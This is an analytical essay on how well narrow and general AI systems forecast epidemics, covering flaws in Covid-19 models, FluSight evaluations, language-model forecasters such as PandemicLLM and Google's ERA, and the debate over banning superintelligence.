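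Covid-19 models often used data from unrepresentative patients. McKee and colleagues note that many drew on particular settings, such as hospital admissions, and that their results should not have been generalised. For example, suppose a model detects 90% of infected patients and correctly clears 90% of the others. On a ward where half the patients have Covid-19, 90% of its positive results are right, but that falls to about 16% in a clinic where 2% have it. A model trained on scans can also score well merely by telling adults from children, if the scans of infected people come from adults and those of healthy people come from children.

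Missing data can make a disease look milder than it is. McKee and colleagues say that researchers commonly dropped every patient with an incomplete record. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients die. If 100 of them die before anyone takes a blood sample, and 100 survivors also lack one, dropping the incomplete records leaves 100 deaths among 800 patients. A model trained on the remaining data would learn from a death rate of 12.5% instead of the true 20%, and the data would exclude the patients who died fastest.

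As with AI benchmarks, test data can leak into the training data. A patient may have several scans, and if a developer divides the scans at random, some patients can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose 300 of 1,000 test scans come from such patients, and the model gets 99% of those right because it has in effect memorised the patients. If it gets 70% of the other scans right, its reported accuracy is 79%, but its expected accuracy on new patients is only 70%.

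Testing at another hospital would expose most of these faults, because the patients, scanners and record-keeping would be different, but many developers never did it. They worked in a hurry and with few images, so it would be unfair to judge medical AI in general by what they produced in 2020. Even an accurate model might not have helped much. Early in the pandemic, the medical imaging researcher Alexander Selvikvåg Lundervold told MIT Technology Review that signs of the disease may not appear on a scan until some time after infection, which limits the use of scans for early diagnosis.

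### Flu forecasts since 2021

Flu forecasters have had years to learn from such mistakes, and their results have improved, though unevenly. The table combines three evaluations of CDC's FluSight project. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* and CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* show how many models failed to beat the same kind of baseline. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives the ensemble's national results, excluding the first weeks of each season.

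| Season | Models that did not beat the baseline | Ensemble's error compared with the baseline's | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 17 of 23 | – | – |
| 2022–23 | 6 of 18 | 30% lower | 81% |
| 2023–24 | 9 of 28 | 26% lower | 91% |
| 2024–25 | – | 44% lower | 92% |

The ensemble's error score was 57% higher in 2024–25 than the year before, but its forecasts were more useful because its lead over the baseline was the largest of any season. The season was severe and had several peaks, so there were more admissions to predict and more room for error, and the baseline's error rose even more than the ensemble's.

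Turning points remained hard to predict. In 2023–24, the ensemble's 50% intervals missed both the rise in November and the decline in January, and the models' coverage was lowest at the peak. New Zealand's forecasts had similar problems in 2025. According to *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), forecasts up to 28 days ahead were slow to pick up the rise in Covid-19, and real-time estimates near the peaks of hospital admissions suggested that epidemics were still growing. This is hard to avoid because, until admissions start to fall, the counts in an epidemic about to peak can look much like those in one with a month of growth ahead.

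*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons. Before the pandemic, statistical models generally did better than both machine learning and models of disease transmission. Since 2021, there has been no consistent difference between the three types. The ensemble was among the top forecasts every year, and teams that had taken part for longer tended to do better.

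A single result can mislead, as two newer models show. Influpaint adapts the technique behind AI image generators to maps of flu admissions. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* reports that Influpaint ranked ninth of 17 in 2022–23, when its 50% intervals contained the outcome only 36% of the time. Its developers then refined it, and it was among the top models in 2024–25. Redman and Mullany entered a different pattern-finding method that same season, described in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (2026). It did well at the start and end of the season but overshot the peak so badly that it finished behind the baseline. The same method ranked first in a Canadian project, but only four models there had submitted enough forecasts to compare.

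McKee and colleagues mention a machine learning algorithm that predicted the course of an mpox outbreak better than traditional methods did. Because the flu rankings change so often, success in one outbreak is little reason to prefer the algorithm in the next.

The best model of a season sometimes beats the ensemble. Delphi's *Season Summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, shows that the top flu model of 2024–25 had about 9% less error than the ensemble. To use that model, an agency would have had to identify it in the autumn. Frutos and colleagues tested something similar by giving more weight to models that had done well over the previous two, four or six weeks. At least one weighted version beat the plain median each season, but not reliably the same one. In 2022–23, two of the weighted averages had about three and a half times the plain median's error. Frutos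 and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median for now, which seems right based on these three seasons.

### Season outlooks and new variants

Each August, CDC publishes an outlook for the whole respiratory season. CDC compares the expected peak in hospital admissions with the previous year's and counts anything within 20% as similar. The figures below come from CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* and *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, with peaks given in weekly admissions per 100,000 people.

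| Season and disease | Expected peak | Previous peak | Actual peak | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25, flu, Covid-19 and RSV combined | similar or lower | 21 | 19.3 | −8% |
| 2025–26, all three combined | similar | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% |
| 2025–26, Covid-19 | similar or higher | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% |
| 2025–26, RSV | similar | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% |

The experts' expectation for the combined total was right both times, and that total is what hospitals most need to know when planning beds. But "similar to last year" is also the obvious baseline, so this success does not show that the experts improved on it. Errors for individual diseases also partly cancelled out in the total. The experts thought the 2024–25 flu season would most likely be similar or milder, but it was the first high-severity season since 2017–18. CDC treats the RSV result as consistent with its outlook, although on these rounded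 figures it fell just outside the 20% range.

The outlooks also provide a small test of whether people can predict new variants. In August 2024, CDC assumed from the timing of earlier variants that one with a strong ability to evade immunity would emerge by November, but none had emerged by the following May. In December 2025, CDC noted more frequent detections of BA.3.2, a variant whose mutations suggested it might evade immunity. By early May 2026, it had not become the predominant variant in the United States.

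EVEscape, the program that ranks mutations by their chance of evading immunity, has done better on a narrower question. Its developers gave it only information from before 2020 and compared its rankings with the mutations that later appeared in the Covid-19 virus. It predicted these about as well as laboratory experiments. That is impressive because the experiments needed antibodies that did not exist until people had been infected or vaccinated. But the developers already knew how the pandemic had gone when they ran the test. The test also covered only which mutations would appear, while hospitals need to know when a variant will arrive and how many patients it will bring.

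### Did anyone act in time?

Researchers have the least evidence about whether forecasts changed decisions, because evaluators score forecasts and seldom record what anyone did with them. CDC used the Covid-19 ensemble in its public communications, but Cramer and colleagues did not measure whether any hospital hired staff earlier as a result. BlueDot correctly named several cities the virus would reach next. MIT Technology Review found that companies like BlueDot say little about who receives their warnings or how clients use them, so outsiders cannot tell whether BlueDot's forecast changed anything.

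Some accurate warnings are too general to guide much action. In February 2020, Metabiota listed countries that were likely to report new COVID-19 cases the following week, including Italy, Iran and the United States. A health minister who read the list would have learned that the virus was coming, but not which city to prepare or how many beds it would need.

A good forecast can also look inaccurate because people acted on it. If a model predicts 1,000 hospital admissions and people respond by avoiding crowds, so that only 600 are admitted, the model scores poorly even though it may have prevented 400 admissions. Cramer and colleagues mention this feedback among the difficulties of predicting a new disease. To measure the forecast's benefit, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened without it, perhaps by comparing places that received the forecast with similar places that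 did not.

The clearest example of people acting on a prediction comes from retail. McKee and colleagues describe researchers who worked with a large retail chain during the pandemic to detect panic buying from online orders, searches and social media posts. They adjusted deliveries of toilet paper, canned soup and household cleaners, and substantially more customers could get these products. The chain could send out its own lorries as soon as the forecast changed, whereas a health agency often has to persuade a government before it can act.

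## Why do pandemic tools use narrow models, and would more general AI do better?

Most of the tools with a known track record, from Google Flu Trends to the Covid-19 ensemble, do one task or a few related ones. McKee and colleagues expected pandemic tools to stay narrow for now because they doubted anyone could ever build ASI. Their conclusion described 2024 fairly well, but it doesn't follow from doubts about ASI. There are better reasons to use narrow models, and these reasons are much stronger for some pandemic tasks than for others.

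### The gap in the primer's argument

General-purpose models lie between narrow algorithms and ASI, so doubt about ASI is not by itself a reason to prefer narrow algorithms. A health agency can use Claude or Gemini to write forecasting code or summarise outbreak reports without needing an ASI. The primer obscures this option by classifying large language models as narrow. If every product on the market counts as narrow, saying that pandemic tools will be narrow doesn't help an agency choose between a language model and a statistical one.

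Even an ASI might use narrow algorithms, much as a mathematician uses a calculator. If asked to forecast next week's hospital admissions in 50 states, it might write a small program, test it and leave it running. So whether ASI is possible has little bearing on what kind of model should produce the weekly forecast.

### Targets and data

A forecast of hospital admissions has a defined target, so developers can measure its error once the actual figures are reported. They can train a small model to predict exactly the quantity that hospitals care about and discard it if it is less accurate than a simple baseline. A chatbot's broader knowledge, such as of law or poetry, helps only if it makes the forecast more accurate.

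Many pandemic tasks, such as deciding whether to close schools, have no clear target, and much of the information in an outbreak is text. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Care* says that language models can work with admission notes, laboratory comments and guidelines without a separate program for each, and that users can redirect them without retraining. It also warns that these models fail in new ways. A clear target is a good reason to use narrow models for forecasting, but that reason doesn't apply to reading a confused report from a rural clinic.

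Data are scarce even for forecasting. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that records of flu hospitalisations for all 50 American states start only in 2020, and that hospitals under-reported for several months. *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs* (Makkuni and Joshi, 2026) notes that some time-series foundation models need about 512 past observations, which is almost ten years of weekly counts. In a fast-changing epidemic, perhaps only the last eight to ten counts are reliable, which is enough to estimate a growth rate but not to train a large neural network.

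Scarce epidemic data is a reason not to train a large model from scratch, but it doesn't rule out using one that has already learned something useful elsewhere. An epidemiologist facing a new virus also has little data on it, but knows what happened in earlier epidemics and how school holidays affect transmission. A general-purpose model has been trained on text about those things too, so it could even have an advantage when data is scarce, if it can use what it has learned to produce better estimates.

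### Calibration, cost, validation and accountability

Hospitals need probabilities as well as a best guess. FluSight and the Covid-19 Forecast Hub require forecasts to include ranges, and years of scores show how reliable those ranges are. When Makkuni and Joshi asked a language model for forecasts, it returned single numbers. They ran it three times to see how much its answers varied, but a model can give the same wrong answer each time, and they acknowledge that repeated runs do not provide prediction intervals.

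Cost is a weaker reason to use narrow models than it used to be. One forecasting system uses prompts of about 300 words, so weekly forecasts for 50 states would take 2,600 prompts a year, or 780,000 words, about the length of eight novels. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. Cost still matters for a system like WHO's EIOS. Using a language model to read 300,000 articles a day, at 500 words each, would mean processing 150 million words daily, so a cheap keyword filter remains useful.

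A better reason to use narrow models is that they are easier to validate. An agency can freeze a small model, test it on past seasons and run the same program next winter, whereas a company may change or withdraw a general-purpose model in the meantime. Past seasons are also a less reliable test for a language model, because its training data may include the results even if the prompt leaves them out. Forecasts submitted before the outcome is known avoid this problem, but they take months to collect.

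Someone also has to answer for a bad forecast. McKee and colleagues describe an exceptionally large gap in knowledge between the officials who buy AI and the companies that make it, and warn of "false confirmations", in which AI reinforces a wrong decision. A critic of a compartment model can point to its assumed length of infection and ask for evidence. A chatbot can generate an explanation for its forecast, but the explanation may not describe how it produced the number. Narrowness mainly makes a tool easier to test, although a neural network that forecasts only flu can be just as hard to inspect as a chatbot.

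### Does specialization always win?

Goldfeder and colleagues make a more general argument for narrow systems. When resources are limited, a system that puts all its capacity into one task can improve more at that task than one that divides its capacity among many. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task worsens performance on another. They think different AI systems should handle protein folding and laundry folding.

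They also rely on the No Free Lunch theorem, which a small forecasting problem illustrates. Suppose a forecaster sees whether admissions rose or fell in each of two weeks and has to predict the third. There are eight possible three-week sequences. Any rule, such as predicting that the latest direction will continue or that it will reverse, is right in four of them, because each two-week history leads to a rise in one sequence and a fall in another. If all sequences are equally likely, no rule can do better than a coin toss.

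Real epidemics produce some sequences more often than others. Infections cause more infections, so a rise often follows a rise. If the direction continues in 80% of weeks, a rule that predicts it will continue is right 80% of the time, and a rule that predicts it will reverse is right only 20% of the time. The first rule would do badly if epidemics changed direction every week, but health agencies don't have to forecast epidemics like that.

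The theorem shows that a forecaster needs assumptions that fit the problem, which is the main point Goldfeder and colleagues draw from it. It doesn't favour specialists over generalists, because a specialised flu model, averaged over every possible sequence, is also no better than a coin toss. A general system can include many sets of assumptions and select one after identifying the problem. If it identifies an epidemic, it can use the rule that suits epidemics.

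The argument from limited resources is stronger, but it assumes that specialist and general models have similar resources. If each gets 100 units of training effort, the specialist can devote all 100 to flu, while a general model that divides them evenly among 100 tasks can devote only one. With a million units, the general model can devote 10,000 to flu, and some of what it learns from other tasks may also help. AI companies spend far more on general-purpose models than health agencies spend on forecasting, so a general model could forecast flu better even if it uses its resources less efficiently.

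Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a broad system can contain specialised components. Some models send each query to the part of the network suited to it, and engineers can combine separate systems. They also accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of computing power tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but will still benefit from training it specifically on proteins.

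An agent called EpiGuard applies a similar idea to epidemics, using a language model to assess evidence and choosing from a pool of forecasting models. *EpiGuard* (2026) reports that no single time-series foundation model was consistently best across surveillance settings, which is a reason to keep several. In one case study, the agent was given 12 weeks of case counts for cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, and forecast a rise before the official outbreak notice, while the baseline methods barely responded. One outbreak isn't enough to tell how often the agent would raise false alarms.

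### Language models as forecasters

PandemicLLM tests more directly whether a language model can forecast an epidemic. In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) adapted Meta's Llama 2 to predict Covid-19 hospitalisation trends in American states. Each prompt describes a state's population, health system, vaccination rates and current restrictions, along with the properties of any new variant. Language models handle series of numbers poorly, so a small neural network first converts recent hospitalisation figures into a form the model can use. The model then assigns probabilities to five outcomes, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase.

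The first test covered 50 states over 16 weeks from September 2022. The middle-sized version, with 13 billion parameters, chose the right category 56% of the time one week ahead, compared with 47% for a simple baseline that used the latest mix of trends across states. Three weeks ahead, the figures were 46% and 34%. The researchers also tried adding a description of the new BQ.1 variant, which a model that accepts only case counts could not have used. With the description, the weighted error of this version's three-week forecasts fell by 28% without any retraining.

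When the model gave its chosen category a probability of at least 85%, it was right only 73% of the time one week ahead and 64% three weeks ahead. The model's confidence does help to identify the better forecasts, which Du and colleagues present as a sign of reliability, but a hospital that took "85%" literally would be overconfident. One week ahead, the smallest and largest versions also did slightly worse than the simple baseline on the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of the whole set of probabilities.

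The published paper, *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to 19 months. The review *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) describes three versions trained on progressively more data, then tested over long periods without retraining. *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such a model when variants change. Its test covers 4,050 forecasts over 81 weeks from June 2021.

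| Percentage of trends classified correctly | Delta and earlier | BA.1 | BA.2 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | All | Weeks to recover after a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC ensemble | 39.3 | 45.8 | 46.9 | 13.9 | 16.5 | 32.5 | – |
| PandemicLLM | 58.7 | 71.3 | 64.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 56.1 | 5 |
| Claude with examples in its prompt | 56.3 | 62.4 | 56.1 | 47.9 | 44.7 | 55.7 | 5 |
| EpiEvolve | 62.4 | 75.1 | 68.7 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 62.9 | 2 |

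PandemicLLM's accuracy fell by more than 20 points between BA.2 and BA.5, so information about variants did not protect it from distribution shift. Claude did almost as well without special training, although its training data may have included information about those waves.

The table is better evidence of how the language models compare with one another than of whether they beat the CDC ensemble. For BA.5 and BQ.1, the ensemble scored below the 20% expected from random guessing among five categories. Its teams did not design their forecasts for this five-way classification, so its scores may partly reflect the conversion into categories.

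EpiEvolve adds a memory to the forecasting model without changing its weights. After each week's results arrive, the system records the forecast, the outcome and a one-sentence explanation of any error. It later retrieves similar cases, but halves the similarity scores of cases from earlier variant periods. An old case with a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.4 and ranks below a current case with 0.5. The system also turns repeated errors into rules and tracks how often each rule is right. This substitute for continual learning produced about 275 more correct forecasts than PandemicLLM in a test of 4,050. But trends in neighbouring states tend to move together, and the variant changed only four times, so the test provides much less evidence than 4,050 independent forecasts would.

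Other results are less favourable to language models. Makkuni and Joshi tested one on 60 Pennsylvania counties, giving it only each county's identifier and last eight weekly figures. The table shows average percentage errors for forecasts one week ahead.

| Method | Counties with few hospitalisations | Middle group | Counties with many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest figure | 23.8 | 22.7 | 17.9 |
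| Exponential smoothing | 26.5 | 22.5 | 15.5 |
| Language model alone | 25.4 | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Statistical model with outside indicators | 35.7 | 31.2 | 26.1 |
| The same, with indicators forecast by the language model | 31.2 | 24.9 | 18.8 |

The general model added little when it worked from only eight numbers, which is unsurprising because so few numbers give it little to reason about. It was more useful for forecasting outside indicators, such as searches about loss of smell, which a statistical model then used. The combination still did not beat exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past figures with an allowance for trend.

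A language model may help more when it supplies something the statistical model lacks. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses a language model to simulate how people change their contacts, while an ordinary epidemic model calculates the infections. This system, GABLE, matched the statistical model ARIMA one week ahead. Two to four weeks ahead, its error was 46% to 54% lower than that of a version that kept contacts at their latest observed level. The forecasts used data from 2020, so the language model's training data may have included how people behaved that year. Its estimates of contact also went wrong when governments later changed their policies, because it had no advance information about those changes.

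Agents can also help build epidemic models or choose policies, but the evidence comes from early tests. *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (2026) found that simply asking a language model for a compartment model often produced inconsistent structures and fragile programs. For example, a model in which people leave one compartment without entering another would gradually lose part of its population. The framework therefore has its agents first draw a diagram of the compartments, which makes errors easier to catch.

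In *EpiWorld* (2026), language-model agents chose restrictions in a simulated epidemic. The best version reduced hospitalisations over eight weeks by 59% compared with the policies that governments had actually used. Those policies had reduced hospitalisations from 1,544 to 406 per 100,000 people in the simulation. The agents planned and were tested in the same simulation, so a mistake in it could make a bad policy look good.

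### General systems that write narrow programs

Google instead has a general-purpose model write the program that makes the forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model writes a program, and ERA runs it and scores its forecasts on past data. ERA then picks a program for the model to rewrite, favouring those that score well and those it has seldom tried to improve. If a series of rewrites stops making progress, ERA can go back to any earlier program.

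ERA used the previous six weeks of data to choose a Covid-19 model for each period of the 2024–25 season. Its average error score was 26, about 10% lower than the Forecast Hub ensemble's 29. The test was retrospective and used data available on 1 May 2025, so ERA may have had corrected figures that the human teams lacked when they made their forecasts.

Aygün and colleagues also had ERA copy eight of the human teams' models from short public descriptions, and six of the copies did better than the originals. ERA then combined pairs of models into 26 hybrids. Altogether, 14 of its strategies beat the ensemble, but with dozens of candidates and only three forecast dates in the comparison, some might have won by luck. The most successful hybrids often contained very simple parts, such as a seasonal average or a model that extends recent trends.

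Live forecasts are better evidence. Google Research (2026) reports that its team began submitting weekly flu forecasts in November 2025 and Covid-19 forecasts late that year, and that by April both were at or near the top of public leaderboards. Nicholas Reich, the biostatistician who runs the leaderboards, consults on the project, but the team had to submit its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's model among the contributors to its forecasts.

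ERA also provides a direct test of whether better general-purpose models produce better narrow ones. Aygün and colleagues gave five language models the same flu forecasting problem. The table shows the error of the best program each one wrote.

| Model that wrote the programs | Best of 1,000 separate attempts | Best from an ERA search of 128 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.6 | 93.1 |
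| Mistral Medium | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.4 | 72.7 |

With ERA's search, the best model's program had 22% less error than the weakest model's. These scores come from the data ERA used to choose among programs, so the difference might be smaller on new weeks. Still, the result suggests more capable general AI can improve forecasts even if a narrow program still produces them.

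This arrangement avoids several problems with using a chatbot as the forecaster. The finished program is ordinary code that an agency can read, freeze and test, and it can take little computing power to run. But a program found by searching for a good score over the last six weeks may fail when a new variant arrives. Human teams face the same risk, though they usually try fewer programs and so have fewer chances to pick one that scored well by luck.

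### What would far greater intelligence add?

Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases and each infected person infects 1.2 others on average. The tenth generation will have about 620 new cases. If each person infects 1.3 others instead, it will have about 1,380. A forecaster that can't tell whether the number is 1.2 or 1.3 can't predict which of these will happen, however well it reasons about everything else.

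The first generation of new cases isn't enough to tell which value is right. It would average 120 cases at the lower value and 130 at the higher one, but chance alone would typically move the count by about 11. With 1,000 initial cases, the averages would be 1,200 and 1,300 and the typical chance variation only about 35, so the two values would be much easier to tell apart. In reality, a few people often infect many others, which makes the counts noisier, so even more data is needed. If better data narrowed the possible values to between 1.24 and 1.26, the forecast for the tenth generation would narrow to between about 860 and 1,010 cases.

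Even if forecasters know the reproduction number exactly, some uncertainty remains. If one infected traveller arrives in a city where it is 1.2, and chance determines how many people each case infects, the chain of infections has about a 69% chance of dying out by itself. A superintelligence could calculate that probability, but it couldn't tell from the reproduction number alone whether this traveller would start an epidemic.

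Samuel Scarpino and Giovanni Petri looked for such limits in real data in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (2019). They measured how regular the ups and downs in case counts were, without assuming a particular forecasting model. For example, three different weekly counts can come in six orders. If all six are equally common, the series is hard to predict, whereas a series with only steady rises and steady falls is much easier. Scarpino and Petri found that single outbreaks were often predictable, but predictability fell as the series grew longer and included outbreaks that behaved differently, at a rate that depended on the disease.

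That limit applies to forecasts based on case counts. A more intelligent system cannot extract information that the counts don't contain, but it might find it elsewhere. Makkuni and Joshi found that none of their models could consistently anticipate changes in hospitalisations, and most forecasts trailed the real changes by about a week. They attribute this partly to a shortage of reliable early signals. Internet searches tended to rise before hospitalisations, but other signals were weak or inconsistent. A better early signal might improve all of their models.

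In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much additional intelligence helps when something else is in short supply, such as data or time for an experiment to run. He argues that intelligence can eventually get around many of these obstacles, and he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, but the reasoning behind it applies to pandemics. A smarter system could choose where to sample wastewater, design a cheaper test or find a signal that nobody has thought to collect.

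A more intelligent AI might also shorten the trial itself by designing a better vaccine, because a larger effect can be detected with fewer cases. If 20 people in the placebo group fall ill and only two in an equally large vaccinated group do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A vaccine that prevented 30% of cases would leave about 14 people ill in the vaccinated group, and a difference between 20 and 14 could easily be due to chance. The trial of the weaker vaccine would have to continue until many more people had fallen ill.

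A superintelligence might help most by designing better vaccines, treatments and surveillance systems, which could change the course of an epidemic. If a better vaccine or test reduced the reproduction number from 1.3 to 0.9, the original 100 cases would shrink to about 35 after ten generations. It would then matter much less whether there would otherwise have been 620 cases or 1,380. McKee and colleagues focused on predictive algorithms, and even a superintelligence might improve on those only modestly for weekly forecasts.

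### Banning ASI and keeping the tools

Some people want to keep the medical benefits of AI without building ASI. The Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping the development of systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and instead building tools that lack at least one of these. Such a rule would still allow AlphaFold and the forecasting programs that health agencies use.

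The boundary is less clear in the bill from Sanders and Casar, because it also covers systems that could help design biological weapons. A narrow program that predicts which mutations evade immunity can help vaccine designers, but someone might also use it to make a virus more dangerous. Keeping narrow tools would therefore still require deciding which ones are safe.

Opponents of a ban on ASI argue that it would delay cures and vaccines that only ASI could find. About 60 million people die each year, so if ASI could prevent one death in ten, a five-year delay would result in 30 million preventable deaths. Supporters of a ban think that ASI might kill everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, a delay that reduced that risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points would save more lives on average than would be lost to the delay, even without counting future generations. The two sides disagree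 mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is and whether a delay would make it less likely.

The number of deaths a delay would cause also depends on what medicine could achieve without ASI. If existing general-purpose models and narrow tools could prevent half of those deaths, the delay would cause 15 million deaths instead of 30 million. The recent gains in forecasting, at least, did not require ASI, since ERA produced its Covid-19 programs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. A ban limited to ASI would probably still allow systems like ERA, but a rule that allowed only narrow AI would prohibit the general-purpose model that writes ERA's programs.
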